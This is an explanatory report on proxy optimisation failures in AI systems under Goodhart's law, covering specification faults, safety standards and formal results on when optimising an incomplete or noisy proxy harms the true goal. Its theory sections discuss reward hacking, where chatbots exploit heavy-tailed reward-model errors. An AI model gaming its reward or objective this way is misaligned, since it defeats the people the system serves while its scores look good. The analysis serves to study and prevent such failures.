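# Proxy optimisation failures in deployed AI, and how they differ from crashes and outages

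## What counts as a proxy optimisation failure

A proxy optimisation failure happens when a computer system does well on the quantity its designers built it to raise or lower, but in doing so undermines or neglects the purpose people deployed it for. The system keeps running, and its scores may improve, while the people who depend on it get worse service. Such failures occur in AI systems that recommend videos, route deliveries or allocate scarce resources such as hospital care. They differ from crashes and outages, in which a defect stops a system from doing what its designers specified. Economists know the underlying problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

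### Purpose, objective and proxy

Suppose a firm delivers cooked meals in one town and promises customers a hot meal within an hour. On an ordinary evening it takes a hundred orders, ninety from streets near the kitchen and ten from a housing estate on the far edge of town. A program called the dispatcher decides which courier carries each order and when. The firm's engineers set the dispatcher to minimise the average delivery time of completed deliveries.

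The *purpose* of a system is what the people who deploy it, or the people it should serve, want it to achieve. In this example, the purpose is a hot meal within the hour for everyone who orders. The *objective* is the quantity that the builders make the system raise or lower, which here is the average delivery time. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used as the objective because nobody can measure the purpose directly or soon enough. The firm cannot see whether a meal arrived hot, and it learns only months later which customers have stopped ordering, but it has a time for every delivery by the end of the evening. An objective is not a proxy if it is the purpose itself, as route length is when someone wants only the shortest route between two points.

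A video service cannot observe whether its viewers spent the evening well, so it uses a proxy, *engagement*, which means clicks, viewing time, reactions, comments and shares. A predictive model is trained to predict a recorded outcome, called a *label*. The label is a proxy whenever it records something other than what the model's builders care about.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which accompany the EU's AI Act and are not binding, draw a similar distinction between a system's objectives, which are internal, and its intended purpose, which is external and includes the context of deployment. An objective may be explicit, such as a cost function encoded by developers, or implicit, so that it has to be deduced from the system's behaviour. The dispatcher's objective could be implicit. If the engineers had trained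 it to copy the choices of experienced human dispatchers who disliked the ride to the estate, it would still put the estate last, even though no line of code mentioned the estate.

Three ways of running the evening show how the average and the promise come apart.

| Policy | Wait near the kitchen | Wait on the estate | Average over completed deliveries | Households served within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
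| Even-handed | 24 min | 50 min | 26.6 min | 100 |
| Near-first | 20 min | 80 min | 26.0 min | 90 |
| Near-only (refuse the estate's orders) | 19 min | no delivery | 19.0 min | 90 |

The even-handed policy is the only one that keeps the promise, but it has the worst average delivery time. Refusing orders from the estate gives the best average, because undelivered orders aren't counted in it. Wei Jiang tells a similar story in *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Researchers asked an AI system for a railway network with the least risk of collision, and it halted all the trains. Jiang gives no source for the story, so it is only an illustration.

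A mere difference between the objective and the purpose does not make the objective defective. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the condition exactly. Let π stand for a policy, G_S(π) for its score on the specified criterion, G_H(π) for its score on the human aim, and Π_H for the set of policies that people would accept. If G_S = aG_H + b, with a positive and both constants the same for every policy, the two scores rank all policies alike and the difference is harmless. Counting in seconds instead of minutes would be a change of that kind. The criterion is defective when at least one of the policies that score best on it is unacceptable:

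arg max G_S(π) ⊄ Π_H

For the dispatcher, G_S is the average with its sign reversed. Near-only scores best, but the acceptable set contains only the even-handed policy, so the condition holds. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, the condition identifies a possible defect and does not predict what a deployed system will do. Other safeguards may block the bad policy. For example, a rule against refusing orders would rule out near-only, but near-first would then have the best average and the estate would still wait 80 minutes.

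The word "thereby" is important in any definition of these failures because the harm must come about through the system's success on its objective. If couriers go on strike while the average happens to look good, customers suffer, but this is not a proxy optimisation failure because the good average did not cause their trouble.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers already had a vocabulary for computer problems. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) arranged it as a chain. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error. An *error* is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Suppose a programmer mistyped the coordinates of one street in the dispatcher's map. The wrong coordinates are a fault, which lies dormant until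 somebody on that street orders a meal. The program then holds a wrong position in memory, which is the error. If nothing corrects the position in time, a courier rides to the wrong street, which is the failure.

So far this describes an ordinary bug. But Avizienis and colleagues measure failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, and the specification only describes that function. A service can therefore fail by breaking its specification or by following one that misdescribes what people needed. Avizienis and colleagues call the cause of the second kind of failure a *specification fault*, and their examples include unwarranted assumptions, misinterpretations and typographical mistakes. The delivery firm made the unwarranted assumption that a low average meant everyone ate on time.

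The firm may even have chosen the average deliberately, because it already had the figures and a better measure would have cost money. Avizienis and colleagues class bad decisions of this kind, often trade-offs made for performance or economy, as deliberate but non-malicious faults. They observe that people often recognise these decisions as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

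*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that "fault", "error" and "failure" lack consistent meanings across standards. It adopts the definitions in the software vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which reverse the order of the first two. An error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. A failure is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. A dispatcher that keeps the estate waiting a long time but stays within every specified limit has not failed in the second sense.

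Avizienis and colleagues count a wrong objective as a fault and any period of incorrect service as an outage, so this report uses narrower terms to distinguish breakdowns from wrong objectives. An *infrastructure fault* is a defect in hardware, software, configuration or network that stops a system from doing what its builders specified. An *outage* is a period in which such a fault makes a service unavailable or badly degraded. A *silent failure* is any failure that raises no error or alarm, whatever its cause. (Avizienis and colleagues would call this "unsignaled"; they reserve "silent" for a service that delivers nothing.) Wrong objectives commonly cause silent failures, but so do some infrastructure faults, so the absence of an alarm is not enough to tell which kind of failure has occurred.

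### Reliable systems that do harm

Safety engineers met the same problem in machines that do not optimise anything. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that neither safety nor reliability implies the other. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses.

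Leveson's leading example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent to Mars. When the landing legs unfolded, they generated spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software treated them that way and shut down the descent engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements. She calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which a part breaks.

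*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a modern equivalent. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed.

Leveson holds that a component that satisfies its requirements has not failed, even if the requirements are bad. Avizienis and colleagues would say that the service failed and that the failure exposed a specification fault. They disagree over words but would agree about what happened to the lander, and on both accounts, making each part more dependable would not have saved it.

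Leveson also distinguishes an organisation's mission from the constraints on how it may pursue it, a distinction that fits the dispatcher closely. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison bystanders. It can make its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. For the meal firm, fast delivery is part of the mission, and not endangering couriers or pedestrians is a constraint. The average delivery time doesn't measure whether the firm meets this constraint, so it could fall by the same amount whether couriers take better routes or ride through red lights.

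### Verification, validation and two standards for cars

Engineers check a system in two ways. *Verification* checks whether the system meets its specification, while *validation* checks whether a system built to that specification meets the need. For the dispatcher, verification means confirming that the program computes the average correctly and finds assignments that lower it, which a test suite can do overnight. Validation means finding out whether customers, including those on the estate, get hot meals within the hour, which can't be determined from the program's own score. Avizienis and colleagues include both when they say that confidence in a system rests on showing that its specifications are adequate and that it is likely to meet them.

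The car industry has written a related division into separate standards. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It starts from the assumption that the intended function is itself safe. Its companion, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where that assumption does not hold. It deals with unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" and excludes faults within the scope of ISO 26262.

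There are two kinds of functional insufficiency, and only the first resembles a wrong objective. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. ISO gives the example of an adaptive cruise control that lets the car drive too close to the vehicle ahead because its designers did not fully specify the following distance. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, as when a correctly specified emergency braking system misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle and brakes on the motorway.

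ISO concedes that one could describe functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it keeps them in a separate standard because they call for different measures. That seems a better reason to separate them than any argument over the meaning of "fault", and it applies equally well outside cars. However, validation under ISO 21448 only assures that a system will meet the acceptance criteria for *identified* hazards. If nobody at the meal firm has thought of the estate, no criterion will cover it.

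### Two tests for sorting failures

Two questions separate proxy optimisation failures from their neighbours.

The *as-specified test* is whether the harm would remain if every component worked exactly as specified. If it would not, the cause is a fault in the ordinary sense.

A failure meets the *better-optimisation test* if the harm would grow were the system to do still better on the same objective. "Better" here means a better recorded value for the objective, whether through a stronger search, a more accurate model or more computing power. For example, moving from even-handed to near-first to near-only lowers the average from 26.6 to 26.0 to 19.0 minutes, while the estate's wait rises from 50 minutes to 80 and then becomes endless.

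| Cause | In the dispatcher | Harm remains if all works as specified? | Better optimisation makes it worse? | Nearest class in the car standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The server stops and couriers get no orders | No | No | Malfunction (ISO 26262) |
| Corrupted data | A bug records one courier's deliveries as taking no time, so the program floods him with orders | No | Possibly, since the recorded average is false | Malfunction (ISO 26262) |
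| Inaccurate model | The program underestimates travel times on hills | Yes, unless the specification sets a limit on prediction errors | No: accurate times would help customers too | Performance insufficiency (ISO 21448) |
| Changed environment | A bridge closes and the old travel times no longer hold | Usually yes, if the specification did not foresee the change | Usually no | Either insufficiency (ISO 21448) |
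| Wrong objective | The program neglects the estate to lower the average | Yes | Yes | Insufficiency of specification (ISO 21448) |

The row on corrupted data shows why the as-specified test should come first. A system that optimises hard for a false reading can do more damage as it improves, so anyone who applied only the optimisation test would mistake the corrupted data for a wrong objective. The Mars Polar Lander shows why the optimisation test is also needed. It would still have been lost if every part had worked as specified, but its software was not optimising any score, so this was a specification failure and not a proxy optimisation failure.

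A sound objective can also become wrong when the environment changes. Before the town built the estate, every customer lived within a few streets of the kitchen, and the average described all of them fairly well. After the town grew, the average was no longer a good measure of whether the firm kept its promise, even though the firm had changed nothing.

Real cases often have more than one cause. Suppose the firm forbids refusals and counts every order in the average, but a bug deletes from the log any order that has waited more than an hour. Deleted orders don't raise the average, so the program serves the estate last. People on the estate wait 150 minutes and everyone else waits 19, so the recorded average is 19.0 minutes, although the true one is 32.1. After an engineer fixes the bug, near-first has the lowest average, at 26.0 minutes, and the estate's wait falls to 80 minutes. Under the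 even-handed policy it would have been 50. The bug therefore caused 70 of the estate's 100 extra minutes, and the objective caused the other 30, which remain after the repair.

Two causes can also combine to do harm that neither would do alone. In one of ISO's examples, a motorway driving assistant steers a wrong path under certain conditions, and the camera meant to detect an inattentive driver fails under others. Harm occurs only when both shortcomings coincide and the driver is not watching, so fixing either one would prevent it. In the dispatcher's case, each cause does harm on its own, and the two effects add together.

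Published classifications divide these cases differently. Pan and colleagues group wrong predictions, data drift, slow responses and infrastructure failures together as technical component failures, and they list the lack of an agreed definition of failure as one of the field's main challenges. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace AI agents to the people who run them, lists proxy over-optimisation among failures on the agent's side and implementation faults, such as endless retry loops, on the operator's. But it also puts overbroad mandates such as "resolve all complaints" on the operator's side, and such a mandate is surely a badly chosen objective. This kind of scheme helps to assign responsibility, but it is less useful for working out whether fixing the software will stop the harm.

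Both tests concern situations that did not happen, so applying them requires evidence. A bad outcome with no visible fault does not prove that the objective was wrong, because a trained system may fail to learn what its objective rewards. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise tracing an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or an interaction of these before blaming the objective.

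### Whose purpose counts

The main objection to the category is that the objective may be exactly what the operator wanted. Perhaps the meal firm loses money on every trip to the estate, or wants to advertise the fastest average in town and considers ten cold dinners acceptable. In that case near-first serves the firm's purpose, nothing has failed from its point of view, and anyone who calls the objective wrong has substituted the customers' purpose for the firm's.

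The objection is partly right. Avizienis and colleagues call failures "subjective and disputable", and official definitions do not settle whose view prevails. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, which leaves out customers and bystanders. ISO likewise defines intended behaviour from the developer's perspective, and acknowledges that it might not match what the driver expects. But ISO judges whether a risk is unreasonable by "valid societal moral concepts", which manufacturers do not set themselves.

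Another option is to count harm regardless of purpose. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reproduces, covers harm to health, rights, property or the environment from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. The definition applies whether or not the operator is satisfied, which makes it useful for collecting cases, but it cannot distinguish a firm that chose a bad measure from one that knowingly chose a harmful aim.

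It is sensible to name the person or group whose purpose the system defeated. The claim that "the dispatcher failed" cannot be checked until someone adds whom it failed, such as the estate's residents. If an operator understood the harm and wanted the result anyway, the problem is a conflict of interest between the operator and the people affected, and measuring the operator's aims better will not fix it.

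There must also be evidence of the purpose other than the bad outcome. Otherwise any result that somebody regrets would count as proof of a wrong objective. The natural place to start is with the aims stated in contracts, design documents, instructions for use and public promises. These are the strongest evidence when they predate the bad outcome. The meal firm promised delivery within an hour, so it cannot easily claim that it never meant to include the estate. But advertising can be vague or insincere, and what a company tells its engineers may be better evidence than what it tells its customers.

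A later correction can also be evidence of what the managers wanted. If they learn about the 80-minute waits and change the objective voluntarily, the old one probably did not express what they wanted. A change that follows a lawsuit or a week of bad headlines is weaker evidence, since the old objective may have matched the firm's real aim until that aim became expensive. The lack of a correction proves little, because managers may keep an objective they dislike if changing it costs money.

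The law sets some purposes that operators cannot waive. For example, a postal service with a legal duty to deliver to every address may not stop serving remote villages to improve its average delivery time. Legal duties are only a minimum, however, and they differ between countries. A restaurant usually has no legal duty to deliver to anyone in particular.

That leaves the people affected, who show their views by complaining, answering surveys or switching to other services. They know things that the logs don't record, such as whether the food was cold. But people who have given up on a service seldom answer its surveys, and those who remain may disagree with each other. Near-first gets dinner to ninety households four minutes sooner, so a vote of all the customers might well favour it. The estate's residents have a stronger argument in the firm's promise to deliver meals within the hour.

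## Theory: when raising a proxy lowers the real goal

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlated with the real goal in past data. A video service may notice that people who watch for longer also report more enjoyment, and start ranking videos by expected viewing time. But the data come from before the service ranked videos that way. Sienicki and Sienicki state the problem formally, with M as the proxy and V as the value that matters. A positive correlation between M and V in past observations does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. An optimiser may choose a policy that leads to situations nobody has observed, where the correlation may not hold.

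The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Neither wording explains why the collapse happens or how much pressure it takes.

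### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a hospital offers a care programme to the patients with the highest risk scores, and each score equals the patient's true need plus a random error. A patient with a very high score probably has a high need, but probably also has an upward error. If need and error follow bell curves of equal width, patients who score 4 points above the mean have needs that average only 2 points above it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest to beat, since one can use Bayes' rule to discount extreme scores. Discounting would correct the hospital's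 estimates of need but not change which patients it chooses, because halving every score's distance from the mean leaves the ranking the same.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. The video service may have learned from videos of five to thirty minutes that longer viewing goes with more enjoyment. Its ranking program then finds ten-hour streams that people leave running while they sleep. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the designers fitted too simple a curve, which was accurate enough in the observed range, from cases where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart with the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and says that the change often comes with little or no warning.

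*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the proxy by some means other than advancing the real goal. Viewers who enjoy a video tend to watch it to the end, so the completion rate is a fair sign of enjoyment. If the service removes the skip button, completion rises without any increase in enjoyment. This can happen even if the service understood the original relationship perfectly, because removing the button changes that relationship.

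*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. Once video makers learn that the service rewards viewing time, they pad their videos with long introductions. People may exploit a proxy through any of the mechanisms above, so this category identifies who breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal more than how they do it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, criticises the adversarial category as too broad to be very useful and doubts that Goodhart's original law was about regressional effects. Such effects may also fall outside a stricter definition of *reward hacking* by Skalse and colleagues, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports. Under that definition, reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy strictly lowers expected performance on the true objective. The hospital's scores do not meet this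 definition. The patients selected have less need than their scores suggest, but they have more need than patients chosen at random, and raising the cut-off selects patients with even greater need.

### A model with a shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. Their model describes the state of the world, s, by L numbers called attributes, each measuring something people care about. The state's true value, U(s), increases with every attribute. A continuous function C(s), which also increases with every attribute, represents the resources a state requires. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, bᵢ.

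People give a machine a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The machine changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. The proxy eventually reaches its highest feasible value or grows without limit. The model includes no other assumptions about the route.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its floor. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so it had not yet reached its maximum. The meal firm's near-only policy was an endpoint of this kind, with service to the estate reduced to nothing.

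Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving missing attributes to their floors need not be harmful, because the floors may be quite high. Their main theorem therefore also requires that, for every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u be *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. This condition ignores the floors. Roughly, it means that pushing the world further and further in any one direction must eventually either exceed the resource limit or make the world worth less than u.

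By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if the following is true. For any level u, any continuous proxy that rises with each of the J attributes it includes, and any missing attribute k, there is a threshold B such that, if the floor of k lies below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings true value down to u or lower. Since u can be as low as one likes, the potential loss has no limit. The result holds whatever algorithm the machine uses and whichever attributes the designers put in the proxy, as long as they leave at least one out.

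Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is their sum. The sum of their squares may not exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Under the constraint, true value can reach at most 20, with each attribute at 5. Maximising the proxy leaves revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, so true value ends at about 14.1.

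### A worked example

The same pattern appears with only two attributes. Suppose a hospital has a budget of 10 million and spends x₁ million on operations and x₂ million on aftercare. True value is ln(x₁) + ln(x₂), so doubling either sum adds the same amount of value. The hospital's planning program counts only operations and maximises ln(x₁). It starts with 2 million on each and 6 million unspent, and it uses the unspent money before taking any from aftercare.

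| Operations | Aftercare | Unspent | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| 8.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 0 | 2.26 | 1.39 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

While part of the budget is unspent, the proxy and the true value rise together, and anyone who checked the program would find that it worked. After (8, 2), every extra million for operations must come from aftercare. Between (8, 2) and (9.9, 0.1), the proxy rises by only 0.21, while true value falls by 2.78. When aftercare is down to about 0.42 million, true value is back at its starting level, although the hospital has spent its whole budget.

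The example meets the theorem's condition. The attributes are s₁ = ln(x₁) and s₂ = ln(x₂), and true value is their sum. Neither attribute can exceed ln(10), or about 2.30, so in any state worth at least u, both must be at least u − 2.30. The set of such states is therefore closed and bounded. If s₂ can fall below u − 2.30, maximising the proxy ends with true value below u. With u set to the starting value of 1.39, this threshold is an aftercare budget of 0.4 million.

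### Objections to the condition

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper awaiting publication, Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain these failures.

The condition is too weak because the harm depends on a low floor, which compactness does not guarantee. Suppose a law requires the hospital to spend at least 1 million on aftercare. The condition still holds, since it does not depend on the floor, but the program now stops at (9, 1). True value there is lower than at (8, 2), but at 2.20 it is well above the 1.39 at the start, so the hospital is still better off than if it had never used the program.

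Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, even though proxies can still fail under such measures. Neth shows this by squeezing an unbounded measure into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. In the hospital example, the values at (2, 2), (8, 2) and (9.9, 0.1) become 0.80, 0.94 and 0.50. The ranking of states doesn't change, so value still declines. But every affordable state is now worth at least 0, so the set of affordable states worth at least 0 is unbounded and the condition fails.

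Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor. When this holds, the first theorem implies that maximising the proxy cannot produce the best state. The hospital meets this condition because its best allocation is 5 million each, with a true value of 3.22.

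Under the *Actual Balance* condition, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are today. The condition requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. The hospital meets this condition if the floor for aftercare is 0.1 million, but not if it is 1 million.

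These conditions are easier to defend than compactness and require less precise assumptions about value. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from worse to better. But it comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. The first theorem shows that the missing attribute ends at its floor, and Actual Balance adds that any such state is worse than the present. Whether that is true of a given system is a factual question, which depends on whether the things its proxy leaves out are in reasonably good condition now and whether losing them would matter greatly. If they are already at their floors, optimising the proxy cannot reduce them further.

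Neth also defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the present state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. With the low floor, the hospital's ideal loss is 3.23 and its actual loss is 1.40. With the higher floor, the ideal loss is 1.02 and the actual loss is −0.81, a gain. Discovering and pursuing the true value is worthwhile if doing so uses up less value than the ideal loss.

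### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider people who review the machine at regular intervals and can replace its proxy or switch it off. In the worst case these reviews achieve nothing, because the machine might destroy an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny proxy gain before the first review. The only safe instruction is then to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient machine, which reduces a missing attribute only as much as it must to raise the proxy. The hospital's program behaved this way when it spent the idle 6 million first.

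If the machine is efficient, people can use a rule to choose the proxy. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the true value gained by raising it slightly, divided by the extra resources this takes. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and no tie makes that choice ambiguous, then any small enough gain in the proxy also raises true value. People can repeat the procedure as long as the machine changes the world only slightly between reviews. At (8, 2), the sensitivity of operations is 1/8 and that of aftercare is 1/2, so reviewers would switch the proxy to aftercare. The program would then move money back to aftercare until both received 5 million, where the sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. If the next review came late, the program would keep taking money from operations until they had too little.

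In a second method, the machine holds every attribute missing from the proxy constant. The hospital's program would then stop at (8, 2), with no decline. Combining the two methods leads to the best feasible state, provided that at each review the proxy contains both the most and the least sensitive attributes and everything else stays constant.

Neth objects that these methods require people to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, when people usually use a proxy because they cannot. The paper suggests the more modest rule of stopping whenever true value starts to fall. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to see if the harm arrives late or something else is changing at the same time. The later section on remedies covers how companies revise their objectives in practice.

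### Rare, large errors

A proxy can also fail when it covers everything that matters but measures it with error. Suppose a service scores a million videos whose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are accurate except for 100 random videos, whose scores bots have inflated by 100 points. If the service promotes the 100,000 highest-scoring videos, nearly all of them are good, and their average quality is about 1.75. If it promotes only the top 100, it picks exactly the inflated ones, whose expected quality is 0, the same as for videos chosen at random.

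Theorems about such cases depend on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as the error gets larger. With a heavy tail, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The bell curve has a light tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as true value V plus an error X that is independent of V, and keep only candidates whose proxy exceeds a threshold t. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then under mild further conditions

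E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

When the proxy's error has a heavy tail, very strict selection on the proxy yields candidates whose expected true value is no higher than that of unselected ones. An extremely high score can come from extreme quality or extreme error, and a heavy error tail makes error much more likely to be the cause. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected candidates instead grows without bound as selection becomes stricter.

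Kwa and colleagues also prove that a common safeguard in training chatbots, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, may not help when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. A model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while staying as close to the original as one likes, by very rarely producing an output with an enormous score. If one output in a thousand earns a spurious million points, the average rises by a thousand even though the other 999 outputs do not change.

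El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how selective people can safely be when they choose candidates by a proxy. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between proxy and true value within the selected group falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong when it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. For errors with thick tails, they warn against selecting a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation in the whole pool. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about half the candidates. With 0.99, it means keeping at least 14%, and safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, their rough formula gives a limit of about one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

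If errors are independent of true value, however, the selected group can never be worse on average than the whole pool, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. Strong selection can still erase the gains from moderate selection.

When a proxy's error depends on the true value, it can make selection fail even if the error has light tails. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a bell curve, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad candidates but has unbiased, light-tailed noise for middling ones. The highest scores still come from middling candidates with lucky errors, so as selection gets stricter, the expected true value of those selected approaches the average for all candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but has a thicker tail the lower the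 true value is. Stricter selection then drives expected true value towards minus infinity.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the theory to errors that depend on true value. If true value and error jointly follow bell curves, and true value varies more than the error, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising true value, even though the correlation between the two within the selected group falls to zero. The paper calls this outcome benign. It also studies a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go together with low true value. Selection then drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. This reverses the ranking from the independent case, so predicting the effect of selection requires knowing how error and value are related as well as how heavy the tail is.

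### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

In the hospital example, true value peaks at (8, 2). Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate such a peak before they reach it, because nobody can write down the true goal as a formula. Without that formula, developers cannot calculate how far the proxy departs from the true goal or know the tail of that discrepancy's distribution, which determines whether more optimisation will help or harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise.

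The premise is sound, but the conclusion does not follow for every system. People who cannot define a good video can still recognise one, so they can check samples, though the result depends heavily on which videos they check. If the video service checked 1,000 random videos out of its million, it would have about a 90% chance of missing all the inflated ones. If it checked the 100 it was about to promote, it would notice the inflated ones before any viewer saw them.

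Checking in advance works less well when the system changes the people or conditions it depends on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has shown. The proxy used to choose the algorithm underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 candidate settings, proxy and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8, yet the setting with the best proxy score has a true score of 986, against 56,539 for the best available setting. Inspecting the first recommendations would not reveal this, because the damage comes from tastes shifting over many rounds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real services. Still, it shows which systems the argument of Maier and colleagues is strongest for.

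Their further claim, that active harm is a plausible default under continued optimisation, has less support. They reason that a complex goal leaves many dimensions in which the discrepancy can grow. That is a reason for concern, but the theorems they rely on cover particular distributions, and no theorem establishes that real discrepancies resemble the harmful ones. As a remedy, they suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. A cautious limit may lower the risk, but developers who cannot locate the breaking point cannot be sure that the limit stops optimisation before it.

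*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that proxy. It also proves a counterpart, Goldilocks' Law, which states that even with little information, some proxy can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. These results support the idea of a limit, but Goldilocks' Law shows only that a suitable level of constraint exists, so a company still cannot tell from it how much capability is too much for its own product.

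### How often real systems meet the conditions

Theory cannot settle how common these failures are, because someone has to check each theorem's assumptions in a particular system. The budget model assumes that a machine can always raise the proxy by sacrificing an attribute the proxy leaves out. This is often true, as when two kinds of video compete for one evening. But attributes may also support each other. If cold meals made customers cancel their subscriptions, a firm that maximised subscriptions would have a reason to keep meals hot even though its proxy didn't include temperature. Floors also limit how far an attribute can fall, and many come from laws, contracts or staff who refuse to go further. The budget theorems also don't predict when the decline will begin. As Neth points out, they concern the long run, and a company may replace its system long before then.

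Researchers have also paid little attention to which formal models would be informative about Goodhart's law. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) reviews several of the main papers on the law, including those by Manheim and Garrabrant and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and finds that none directly addresses this question.

The size of real errors is easier to investigate, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in applications. Kwa and colleagues began with two reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers in place of human judges. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. These scores are the proxy itself. The researchers could not observe its error directly, but a light-tailed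 proxy usually means a light-tailed error.

The theorems for independent errors imply that such models should be safe to optimise, but in experiments with other reward models, true performance has declined under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value, so that the answers with the most inflated scores also tend to be worse. They do not rule out that better search methods would find heavy tails.

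## Training experiments: what happens as optimisation gets stronger

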